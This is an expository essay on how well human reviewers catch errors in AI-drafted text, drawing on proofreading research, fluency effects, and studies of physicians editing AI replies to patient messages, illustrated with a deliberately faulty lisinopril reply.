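Hayes, Flower and colleagues sorted faults by the reading skill that reveals them. For instance, a reader who can decode words will notice misspellings, and one who considers the audience will notice the wrong tone. For AI drafts, it is more useful to sort faults by the standard a reviewer needs to notice them, because she may have some standards and lack others.

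Suppose a patient started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, a month ago. She writes that she has had a dry cough for two weeks and is tempted to stop the tablets. Her record gives the dose as 10 mg. The physician intends to switch her to another drug this week, so she wants the patient to phone the clinic. The AI has drafted this reply:

> Thank you for getting in touch. A dry cough is a common side effects of lisinopril and is usually harmless. Please keep taking your one daily tablet (20 mg) in the morning until your next appointment in June. You can take your evening tablet with or without food. I hope you feel better soon.

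The draft contains one fault of each kind.

| Fault | Standard that exposes it | Where the reviewer can find the standard |
|---|---|---|
| "a common side effects" | Language rules | In her knowledge of English |
| One daily tablet in the morning, then an evening tablet | The text's own consistency | On the page |
| A dose of 20 mg | Outside facts | In the patient's record |
| Waiting until June | The writer's purpose | In the physician's plan for this patient |
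| No question about swelling of the face, lips or tongue, a rare but dangerous reaction to the drug | What ought to be present | In medical knowledge, applied to this message |

A good proofreader with no medical training could find the first two faults from the page alone. She would have no reason to doubt the 20 mg, which is an ordinary dose. A pharmacist with access to the record could correct the dose, and would probably think of the swelling too. Neither could know that June is too late, because the draft's advice is coherent and polite, and only the physician knows she wants to change the drug this week.

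The last fault is missing content, something the draft should say but doesn't. The other four faults are in words that a reviewer can stop at and question, but to find missing content she has to think of the question about swelling herself and then notice that the draft omits it.

The boundaries between these kinds depend partly on the reader and the text. A physician would reject a dose of 2,000 mg without opening the record. If the draft had announced two questions and asked only one, a proofreader could tell that something was missing. Even a careful reader can miss a fault that is visible on the page. In a 1992 paper, José Otero and Walter Kintsch examined why readers fail to detect outright contradictions in short texts. To notice the problem with the evening tablet, the reviewer has to remember the morning one, and a reader who has already understood the message as "keep taking your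 tablets" may not go back to compare them.

### Checking your own text and someone else's

If writers read the version in their heads, they should be poor judges of their own text. Consistent with this, Elsa Bartlett reported in 1982 that schoolchildren found ambiguous references more easily in other children's texts than in their own. A typical case is a "he" that could refer to either of two boys. The author knows which boy she meant, so she doesn't notice the ambiguity.

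Adults make a similar mistake about what other people can understand. *Lifting the curse of knowing* describes an experiment by Epley and colleagues in which people read about someone leaving a voicemail that could be sincere or sarcastic, such as one saying there was no better way to spend Tuesday evenings than at a dancing class. The readers already knew that the speaker found the class dull. People who have this kind of information tend to overestimate how clear the speaker's intention will be to someone who lacks it. A physician who has just read the patient's record is in the same position, whether she writes the reply herself or reviews an AI draft. If the draft says "your recent result" and the patient has had three tests, the physician may not notice that the patient could be unsure which result it means.

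Research on spelling mistakes and wrong words gives a less consistent picture. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) reviews a series of experiments that began with Betty Ann Levy's in the 1980s. Levy had some people read a correct version of a short passage several times before proofreading a version with misspellings, such as "ahout" for "about". Others saw only the version with misspellings. Those who already knew the passage found about 10% more of the errors, and found them faster. In 1986 Levy and colleagues found that familiarity also helped with wrong words, such as "sale" for "sail", so they could rule out the explanation that people were merely scanning for odd-looking strings of letters. One remaining possibility is that readers who already understand a passage can pay more attention to its words.

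This evidence suggests that authors should be excellent proofreaders of their own text, since they know it better than anyone. Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton tested this in 1993. Their participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, each proofread one of three texts: their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by someone else, or someone else's essay that they had first read three times in a correct version. The researchers had added errors to all the essays, such as "student like" for "student life", and told the participants so.

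People who proofread their own essay found 20% fewer errors than people who proofread a familiar essay by someone else, and they also did worse than people with an unfamiliar essay. Among people checking someone else's essay, those who were familiar with it found 7% more errors. Familiarity had also helped in Levy's experiments. Daneman and Stainton concluded that authors were too familiar with their own essays and filled in from memory what they expected to see. In a second experiment, people waited two weeks before proofreading. Authors then did as well on their own essays as others did on a familiar essay by someone else.

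Burgoyne tried to reproduce the effect in two eye-tracking experiments, reported in *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*. The first found no disadvantage for authors. In the second, authors studied their own essays to become overfamiliar with them, and even then the disadvantage was weak and not statistically significant. The kind of error mattered more than who had written the text. People missed wrong words more often than misspellings, and missed errors in function words, such as "of" and "the", more often than in words that carry the content. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, found more errors, but those with better reading comprehension did not.

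So it is doubtful that authors are much worse than other people at finding typos, and a delay may remove any disadvantage. The evidence about ambiguity is more relevant to AI drafts. An author has trouble seeing that a sentence is ambiguous because she knows what she meant, so a reviewer without that knowledge has an advantage.

These proofreading experiments leave out the faults that an author's knowledge would most help her find. Everyone who reads "student like" knows that it should be "student life", so the author knows no better than a stranger what the text should say. She would have an advantage if the essay had left out her main reason for disliking student life, but Daneman and Stainton planted no errors of that kind, and neither did Levy or Burgoyne.

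A person who reviews another writer's text can try to infer what the writer intended, or ask. With an AI draft, the reviewer is supposed to supply the intention herself. If she hasn't worked one out, she may infer it from the draft, and a reasonably coherent draft will always serve a purpose inferred from it. For example, someone who reads the reply about the cough without a plan of her own would naturally assume it was meant to reassure the patient until June, and would find that it does this rather well.

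### Fluent prose and the sense that a text is right

Psychologists call the ease with which a person processes something "fluency," and people treat it as evidence about other things, such as whether a statement is true. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that made them easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, while their judgments of the hard-to-read ones were at chance level.

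Wording can also make a claim seem more accurate. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people rated unfamiliar sayings as more accurate when they rhymed. "Woes unite foes" seemed truer than "Woes unite enemies", though they mean the same thing. The difference shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. This suggests that a reviewer can partly discount good prose if she is thinking about it.

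Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people had more confidence in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The study looked at answers to questions, so the finding may not fully apply to a reply or briefing that the reader has to approve. But a reviewer who can't check a claim, much like those participants, has to judge it by how it sounds.

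The surface quality of a text was once a more useful clue to errors in its content. People who write carelessly often think carelessly too, so a page full of typos was a reasonable warning to check the numbers. Readers do judge writers by their mistakes, although *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email* finds that readers' reactions vary with their own personalities. A language model can state the wrong dose in a clean, well-organized paragraph, and a reviewer who is used to checking polished text less closely may miss the error.

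The effect of fluency depends on what the reviewer already knows. People in these experiments mostly couldn't judge the statements independently, since few would have known where Osorno was. A physician who remembers prescribing 10 mg won't believe a draft that says 20 mg just because it is well written. Fluency probably influences her most on claims she can't check against her own knowledge, and there are more of these when AI writes the draft.

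Reading more slowly might help a reviewer find some faults. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment that compared reading aloud with reading silently and with reading in an awkward font, and cites it in support of the common advice to read a text aloud when checking it. Reading aloud makes it hard to skip words, so it should help catch errors like "a common side effects". But it doesn't give the reviewer a new standard to check the text against, so a physician could read the whole reply aloud without learning that the dose was wrong.

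### Which faults are easier to find in an AI draft

A reviewer should most easily catch bad wording and sentences that confuse a newcomer. She didn't write the draft, so she is less likely to read an intended sentence in place of the actual one. Unfortunately, this helps most with faults that current models seldom produce. When a model does use a wrong word, the word will usually be spelled correctly, and Burgoyne's participants missed wrong words more often than misspellings.

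Contradictions are harder to predict. A reviewer who reads the whole draft in one sitting may notice that it mentions both a morning and an evening tablet more readily than an author who wrote those sentences ten minutes apart. But the author had to decide when the patient should take the drug, and once she had chosen the morning, she would be unlikely to write about an evening tablet.

Errors of fact should be harder for a reviewer to find than for someone who wrote the text from the record, unless the reviewer opens the record too. An author has to find a dose before she can write it down, while a reviewer sees one already in the draft and has to decide to doubt it. If the reviewer checks each claim against its source, she can do as well as an author, and perhaps better, since she isn't relying on her memory of what she looked up.

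The reviewer is at the greatest disadvantage in finding faults of purpose and missing content, because many of the goals in a writer's goal network form only during composing, which she did not do. An expert already has some of the standards she needs to find these faults. Flower and colleagues thought that experienced revisers recognize problems as familiar patterns, much as chess masters recognize positions. A physician who has treated hundreds of people with lisinopril may think of swelling whenever she reads about the drug, whoever wrote the reply. Her experience helps less with details specific to one patient, such as a two-month trip abroad mentioned in the last line of the patient's message.

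## How much people change a draft written by AI

How much the reviewer changed is the easiest part of a review to measure. Researchers often report edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version of a text into another. Changing "20 mg" to "10 mg", for example, gives an edit distance of one. In experiments and classrooms, people tend to keep most of an AI draft, but clinicians at most hospitals that have tried AI drafts ignore the majority of them.

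### An experiment with 891 abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write new abstracts for 45 computer science papers published that year, using extracts from each paper. They recruited people with some background in computer science through Prolific, an online platform for paid participants. The final data included 297 participants, who each edited three abstracts, for a total of 891. Some participants edited the published, human-written abstracts and others edited the AI-written ones. Only some in each group learned which kind they had.

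Participants earned $15 for taking part and, as an incentive to edit well, could earn another $15 if at least two of three reviewers voted to accept a randomly chosen one of their abstracts. They could read the extracts beside the abstract, and the software blocked copying to make it harder to give the task to a chatbot. The reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited version with the published abstract and scored it from 0 to 100 without knowing whether it had started as human or AI text. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept.

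| Abstract the participant edited | Mean edit distance (characters) | Share that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source not disclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source not disclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

Without disclosure, participants changed AI abstracts by about 65 characters less than human ones. This difference is statistically significant but amounts to roughly ten words. The amount of editing varied far more than that between people, with a standard deviation larger than the mean in both groups. Almost none of this variation was explained by which abstract a person was given.

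Participants also rated the AI abstracts more readable than the human ones (73.0 versus 67.9 out of 100). The more readable they found an abstract, the less they edited it, whether a human or an AI had written it. Research on fluency would predict this, but participants gave these ratings after editing, so some may have rated a text highly because they had left it alone. Their trust in AI and experience with it made little difference.

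People with doctorates, by contrast, edited AI abstracts more than human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced academic writers notice the peculiarities of AI text, while less experienced ones take its fluency for quality. That may be right, but the result shows only that people with doctorates changed more, and some of what they changed may have been fine. Participants who said they could usually recognize AI text also edited it more heavily than those who said they couldn't, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as how confident people were in the abstract.

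Disclosing the source reduced editing most for human text. Participants changed human-written abstracts by an average of 310 characters when they didn't know the source and 248 when they did, perhaps out of deference to the author. For AI abstracts, the average fell from 245 to 211 with disclosure, although the paper's conclusion states that they received more extensive edits. That fall was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between AI and human text when everyone knew the source. Edits to AI abstracts fell most among people who said they would use AI for this kind of writing themselves.

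Reviewers accepted similar shares of abstracts from all four groups. The largest difference, between AI abstracts with and without disclosure, was not statistically significant. Heavier editing generally went with a better chance of acceptance, but the group that edited least had the highest acceptance rate, so the amount of editing can't explain that group's result. Acceptance is also a crude measure. A score of 50 meant that the edited and published versions were equally good, so reviewers in effect judged almost three quarters of the edited human abstracts to be better than the published ones. It seems more likely that the reviewers were generous.

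The researchers also ran the AI abstracts that participants had been paid to improve through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Pangram still classified around four in five as AI-written. The share it no longer classified as AI-written was 18% when participants hadn't known the source and 23% when they had.

### Replacing words or rebuilding sentences

Edit distance measures the size of a change but not its kind. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the keystroke records of the same experiment. They dropped 22 sessions in which participants seemed to have used AI after all, which left 869 logs containing about 236,000 edits. They grouped the edits into 3,941 bursts, starting a new one whenever a participant paused for more than two seconds or jumped to another part of the text.

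A clustering program sorted the bursts by features such as length, direction of movement and the mix of insertions and deletions. The researchers then grouped the clusters into four families. Substitution (replacing words in place) made up 30% of bursts, expansion (adding text) 28%, and pruning (removing text) 23%. The remaining 19% were restructuring, in which the editor reworks a larger stretch, usually a sentence or more, with a mixture of operations.

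Participants without a postgraduate degree used much the same mix of edits for AI and human text. Those with a master's degree or doctorate, who supplied 37% of the data, edited the two differently. When they knew that an abstract came from AI, restructuring fell from an estimated 38% of their bursts to 22%, and substitution rose from 23% to 41%. Disclosure had the opposite effect on their editing of human text, where restructuring rose from 25% to 36% and substitution fell from 36% to 18%.

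Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text that makes educated editors unwilling to work on it in depth. The keystroke logs don't record motives, though, and a simpler possible explanation is that people who know AI wrote a text look for words that sound like AI and replace them. In Hazra's follow-up interviews, people who had edited AI abstracts did talk about simplifying the language. But Hazra and colleagues also concluded from those interviews that disclosure encouraged people to restructure instead of making surface edits, the reverse of what the more educated participants did with AI text. There were only six interviews, so the keystroke logs are better evidence.

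These editors made narrower changes when they knew that AI had written the text, even though one might expect a reviewer to look harder in that case. Narrower changes aren't necessarily worse, however. Da Silva and colleagues scored the abstracts on automated measures of style, such as how clearly each sentence shows who is doing what and how well the sentences connect. By these measures, substitution did the most to repair weak passages and restructuring did little. Editing also seemed to make the best passages slightly worse, though chance alone would produce some of that decline, since a passage with an unusually high score has more room to fall than to rise.

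The AI abstracts started with clearer sentences than the human ones but weaker connections between sentences, and both differences remained after editing. A reader who works through a text phrase by phrase is unlikely to fix how its sentences fit together. None of these measures assesses whether an abstract is true or whether it omits the paper's main result.

### The limits of edit distance

Review depth is how far a review goes beyond wording to structure, facts, missing content and purpose. Edit distance measures it poorly. In the drafted reply about lisinopril, correcting the dose changes one character, while deleting "I hope you feel better soon." removes 28. Moving a sentence to another paragraph can count as twice its length, although its words stay the same. The edit distance is zero when a physician checks each claim against the record and finds nothing wrong, and also when a physician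 approves the draft unread.

Comparing the first version with the last also misses some of the edits made in between. *Product vs. Process* (2025) examined 39 expository texts that students learning English wrote with AI chatbots. On average, AI wrote 84% of a finished text. The researchers counted about seven edits per text from the finished texts, and nearly eleven per session from screen recordings of 25 sessions. Short chunks made up 77% of the edits in the finished texts but 58% of those in the recordings. The two methods define an edit differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a finished text makes the editing look lighter and more local than it was.

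People can also revise by asking the AI for another version. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) collected 36 texts from writers, most of whom had experience with marketing campaigns. Some wrote a single prompt, while others went back and forth as many as 18 times, adjusting the tone or combining parts of several drafts. An automated comparison of AI drafts with final versions found minor edits or none in 58% of cases, moderate edits in 16% and major rewrites in 25%. Writers who made few or no edits may have accepted the first draft they got, or they may have rejected several before it.

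Every participant in Hazra's trial edited a text they hadn't written, so the trial compares human sources with AI sources but doesn't compare delegating a text with writing it. Participants who received a published abstract had no more of its author's goal network than those who received an abstract by GPT-4o. The trial therefore can't show whether the official with the night-bus briefing would change less in an AI draft than in one of her own.

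The researchers didn't plant any errors, and they had checked GPT-4o's extracts for accuracy before using them. If the AI abstracts were mostly sound, light editing was the right response. Participants changed the human abstracts more, even though these had already passed peer review at leading conferences. So the number of edits doesn't measure how much was wrong with a text, and fewer edits may mean the draft was better.

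### Revising one's own draft

We lack a direct comparison of how people revise drafts they wrote and drafts they delegated. *StepWrite* (2025), a paper on tools for composing by voice, comes closest. The same people wrote and replied to messages in several ways, including dictating the text themselves and having ChatGPT compose it in a spoken conversation, and then corrected the drafts by hand. They made significantly more changes to the drafts they had dictated than to ChatGPT's. On average, they made 2.7 word-level edits to each new message ChatGPT drafted and 1.6 to each reply.

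But a dictated draft is a transcript of someone thinking aloud, with false starts and little punctuation, so it needs tidying no matter who reviews it. The result shows that ChatGPT produces cleaner text than dictation does, but not whether people scrutinize their own words more closely than ChatGPT's. A fair test would compare drafts of similar quality.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) compared people writing alone with people who received short AI suggestions. Those with suggestions made fewer edits, and 28–30% of the AI's text ended up in their final drafts. When the researchers matched the suggestions to the writer's own style, people accepted more of them and felt more ownership of the result, but did not edit significantly more or less. Someone writing alone makes many edits while working out what to say, like the teacher who rejected two opening sentences for *Seventeen*. Someone who accepts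 a finished phrase won't make some of those edits. The drop in editing might therefore reflect lost planning or only fewer typing mistakes, and we can't tell which from the number of edits.

*Learners' awareness of AI as originator of an academic text during revision* (2025) compares revising AI text with revising passages by fellow students. The comparison is useful for studying group work, but again neither text is the reviser's own.

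### What clinicians do with their drafts

Unlike Hazra's participants, who had to work with the text they were given, clinicians can discard a draft and write their own reply, and they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several trials in working medical records systems. Clinicians used 12% of drafts in one trial and 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later follow-up that added nurses, but they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. At the New York health system, refining the prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*.

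*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher use at a Dutch university hospital, where clinicians used the draft in 58% of replies. The final text matched the draft by at least 10% in only 43% of those replies, but in that group the overlap was 86% on a measure of shared words. Clinicians apparently either kept most of a draft or discarded nearly all of it, so a figure for "use" that counts every draft someone opened would overstate how much AI text reaches patients.

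Ignoring a draft can help oversight, because a physician who writes the reply herself makes the usual small reviews as she composes. But she may have read the draft first, which takes time. In New York, the system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reading the draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone.

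Using a draft saves little time or none. The New York clinicians responded about 7% faster when they used one, a difference of around 20 seconds. But they chose which drafts to use, and may well have used them for the easy messages. In the Dutch hospital, a reply took 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, not a significant difference. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, unchanged reply times and longer replies.

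AI drafts may still make the work feel easier. In one trial that Hu and colleagues describe, clinicians spent as long on messages as before but reported significantly less exhaustion and a lighter workload. Hu and colleagues also mention examples from San Diego in which physicians kept a draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance. A deep review of an AI draft ought to look like this, but a few examples can't establish how often it happens.

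### How one study came to mean both more work and less

Dartmouth's announcement of its 2026 study warns that editing a reply can take longer than writing one. It also says that adapting the AI to how individual physicians communicate can reduce editing by 26%. A trade report in JUCM is titled *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*, but its text describes a 25–26% cut in expected editing. In the study itself, no clinician edited a draft and nobody timed any editing.

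*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses 146,000 conversations from the patient portal of a single rural health system. The researchers trained models on about 144,000 of these and used test sets of only 100 to 300 messages each. For each test message, they compared a model's draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the draft. They counted anything found only in the clinician's reply as an expected addition, and anything found only in the draft as an expected deletion.

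Suppose the clinician's reply has 10 sentences and the AI's draft has 20, four of which match hers. Turning the draft into her reply would take 22 changes, because she would delete 16 sentences and write six. If nothing had matched, it would have taken 30 changes, because she would have deleted all 20 sentences and written all 10 herself. The four matches therefore reduce her editing by 8/30, or 27%. In general, with M matching sentences, D sentences in the draft and R in her reply, the reduction is 2M/(D + R).

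These invented numbers are close to the real ones. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 26%. About a fifth of its text matched the clinician's reply, and it covered 43% of what the clinician had said.

The 27% is a saving compared with a useless draft of the same length. With no draft, the clinician would have written 10 sentences and deleted none, so she makes 22 changes with the draft instead of 10 without it. If deleting a sentence took as long as writing one, a draft would save work only when more than half of it matched, and no model came near that. Deleting is much quicker than writing, but she also has to read 20 sentences to find the four worth keeping. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

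The claim about extra work is based on judgement. Burdick, a doctor on the team, says that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch. He guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. He also says that colleagues already save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Dartmouth says the team plans to study actual editing time.

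"Expected editing" is based on the assumption that a clinician would edit every draft until it said exactly what she would have said. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the expected reduction was only 24%, slightly below the best AI result, so much of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between clinicians. A physician might well send a colleague's reply unchanged, though she would have written a different one. Clinicians would probably also edit AI drafts less than this measure implies, but the changes they skipped could include some that the patient needed.

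Questions are the most likely of these changes. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. When three small models not adapted to the task wrote the drafts, questions about symptoms appeared in 2% and questions about medication in 5%. A medical assessment appeared in 89% of those drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Training the models on the kinds of content clinicians include raised the figures for questions to 29% for symptoms and 20% for medication, and larger models may do better still.

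In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. The physician's reply asked whether she might be pregnant. A physician who thought of that question could add it to the draft in only 22 characters ("Could you be pregnant?").

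## Whether reviewers catch the errors in AI drafts

To find out how often physicians would add a question like that, a researcher has to know beforehand that the draft lacks it. She can then calculate a detection rate, the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Few studies of AI drafts make this possible. Most of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues review had people rate AI replies for qualities such as accuracy and empathy, which tests the draft rather than the person checking it. Other studies rely on physicians' feedback, which can't include the errors they missed. For example, epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a pilot that covered 384 hospital discharges and gathered detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries.

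### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review, edit and "send". The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, and the researchers knew where the errors were.

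Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts with errors. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes that can look like a stomach virus because it causes vomiting and abdominal pain.

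According to epocrates's synopsis of the study, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the detection rate for each draft was 25% to 35%. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. The other 19 each left at least one escaped error, which is an error that survives review and reaches whoever uses the text.

Between 65% and 75% of the physicians sent each faulty draft with the error still in it, including the 35% to 45% who sent it unedited. So 20% to 40% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of careful review would have missed the errors in those replies.

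The typo is surprising, because language errors should be easier to catch than most. Some physicians may have noticed it and decided that the patient would understand. Reviewers can also easily read the right word into a misspelled one, especially the name of a drug they prescribe every week. The clot and the sick child are more troubling, because a physician apparently needed only the message and her medical training to see that the reply was dangerous.

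Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions whether the physicians could open patients' records or had other work to do at the same time. Access to records would probably have made little difference to these four errors, since none seems to depend on a detail in a patient's chart. Other work could matter more, because if the physicians were only reviewing messages, they may have caught more errors than they would in a busy clinic. But no real patient was waiting for these replies, so they may have taken less care.

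The most important omission in both accounts is a comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. A physician replying to the child's parent without a draft would have had to decide for herself what was wrong with the child, and she might have thought of diabetes. But physicians also miss diagnoses without AI. The draft did a good deal of harm if a third of physicians would have missed this diagnosis without it, but none if three quarters would have.

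The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out the idea that a qualified physician's approval reliably stops serious errors. Nineteen of the 20 physicians let at least one through, and even a cautious estimate from that figure puts the proportion at about three quarters for this set of messages. The sample is too small to show which of the four errors is hardest to find. If 15 out of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, and for 13 out of 20 the range is about 41% to 85%, so the two ranges largely overlap. The study also can't provide a general detection rate, since other drafts would contain other errors.

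Afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 considered them safe to use. Only one physician had sent no errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient a message containing an error.

### Physicians who also wrote their own replies

An older study, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), did collect physicians' own replies. In 2023, six radiation oncologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston each answered 26 messages from fictional cancer patients as they normally would. They then edited GPT-4's drafts for the same messages until the drafts were acceptable to send.

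The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. Two physicians who had not taken part sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. By this measure, the edited drafts didn't differ significantly from the unedited ones, but they differed sharply from the same oncologists' own replies. GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the oncologists' own replies to include instructions to come in, urgently or otherwise, and more likely to include long explanations of the condition and recommendations for how patients could manage it themselves.

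Psychologists call this anchoring: people who are given an answer tend to stay close to it, even when they would have reached a different one on their own. The oncologists had already answered these messages once, so they had a chance to form their own goals, but they still kept most of the AI's content. The content of their replies also became more similar, with agreement between physicians rising from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues worry that physicians were adopting the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the model to phrase their own.

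A more favorable reading is that physicians who write 34-word replies leave out advice they would gladly include if someone else did the typing, so keeping a paragraph of sound advice is not a failure of review. The missing instructions to come in are harder to explain this way, because they are short and a patient may need them more than the advice.

The study is also the source of a common figure for the danger of unedited drafts. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologists judged that a draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one rating, a risk of death. Most of these drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or conveyed it badly. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the research, adds that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing. Both figures describe a model from 2023 and are now out of date. They also depend on the oncologists' vigilance, since an oncologist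 who overlooked a dangerous sentence would have rated the draft as safe and left it out of the 7.1%.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Two more surgeons then rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

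The answers written from scratch received 14 harmful ratings, compared with seven for the drafts that surgeons edited directly and five for those they revised by giving instructions. Answers that began as AI drafts also scored significantly higher for accuracy and completeness. Yet the surgeons who could edit the drafts directly changed only 34 of the 144. Hu and colleagues describe a similar result from 2024, in which retina specialists gave the highest overall quality marks to answers by an expert working with GPT-4.

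The surgeons writing from scratch may not have done their best work. Their answers averaged 90 characters, roughly one sentence, and it is easy to leave a warning out of an answer that short. One surgeon recalled constantly wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" But physicians with full inboxes also write short replies, so these answers may fairly represent what physicians would write without an AI draft.

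The surgeons did catch some clear errors. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery. Of the two surgeons who reviewed it, one corrected the statement and the other had the model delete it. In other cases, surgeons left in statements they disagreed with. One draft advised patients to wait a week before washing their hair in the bath. One surgeon would have said two weeks but kept the advice because it was "not completely wrong". One of Bhat's participants gave nearly the same reason for accepting suggestions about social media. A low detection rate may therefore be partly due to reviewers tolerating faults they noticed.

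These results are compatible with those of Biro and colleagues. Suppose that 5% of AI drafts contain a serious error and physicians miss two thirds of those drafts. About 3% of replies will then go out with a serious error, and a hurried physician writing from scratch might well make serious errors more often. AI drafts could therefore improve the average reply even if the review is poor. But most of the safety would then come from the quality of the drafts, and a hospital could not rely on physicians to catch the remaining errors.

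### A missing instruction and a wrong angle

One study does compare people who edited a draft with people who wrote the same content themselves. It looked at audio description, which is narration of what happens on screen for people who are blind or have low vision. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people with no experience of audio description to describe five videos of about two minutes each. They wrote one description from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four. Two drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and two from a better system that used professional guidelines and the video's context. Everyone could watch the videos, so they could always check the drafts against them.

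A cooking video about fritters prominently displayed an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, but both AI drafts omitted it. The instruction was included by 14 of the 16 people writing from scratch, 5 of the 8 editing the better draft, and 1 of the 6 editing the poorer draft.

The difference between 14 out of 16 and 5 out of 8 could easily be chance. The difference between the writers and all 14 editors, of whom six recovered the instruction, is harder to attribute to chance, although the researchers chose this example from many after looking at the edits. We would expect such a difference if composing prompts people to notice things. One participant preferred to work without a draft to avoid a "bias for observation", though eight others said the drafts helped them notice things they might have missed.

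Do and colleagues suspect that the people with the poorer draft were too busy repairing it to notice what was missing. That's plausible, since participants deleted an average of 11.3 passages per session from the poorer drafts, compared with 1.1 from the better ones. But nearly two thirds of the deletions from the poorer drafts came from a single neuroscience video, so it's less clear how busy the six people editing the fritters video were. Three of them did add another missing detail, the half tablespoon of oil.

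Editors did worse with statements that were slightly wrong. The better draft for an origami video said to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The better draft for the neuroscience video said that a circle surrounded the center of the neuron, but it surrounded the center of the dendritic section, where the cell receives signals. Two of 15 editors revised this sentence, and one of them only removed the word "center".

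### Do people catch what stands out?

Do and colleagues suggest that editors catch problems that are conspicuous and easy to verify. This would explain why editors restored the missing baking powder far more often than they corrected the angle, even though missing content ought to be harder to find than a wrong statement. The video helped editors notice the omission by displaying the missing words, whereas a physician has no on-screen reminder of a question she has forgotten to ask.

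Ease of verification is a less convincing explanation. An editor can check the angle by replaying a few seconds of video, but she will only do that if she already doubts the number. The neuron is different, because someone who has never studied biology could look at the diagram and still not know which part is circled.

How easily a reviewer notices an error seems to depend on what the reviewer is reading for, as well as on the error itself. The physicians in Biro's study had the knowledge to catch the error in the child's case, where the signs were supposedly textbook. A physician trying to work out what was wrong with the child would probably have noticed those signs, but one deciding whether a kind and sensible reply about stomach viruses was good enough to send may not have.

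Nobody has tested this properly with these materials. The baking powder and the angle differ in the kind of error, the video and its difficulty, so any of these could explain the difference. A better experiment would put the same error in a prominent place for some reviewers and an obscure place for others, and separately vary how long the error takes to check.

Editors can also be anchored by a draft's wording while improving its content. One participant, editing a description of a scene from the animated film *Tangled*, added an action that the draft had omitted but still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did. Editing can also introduce errors. Another participant expanded a sentence about fritters with chili sauce and changed the sauce to ketchup, though the video shows only something red. A detection rate doesn't count errors that reviewers introduce, so a reviewer could find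 every error in a draft and still submit a faulty text.

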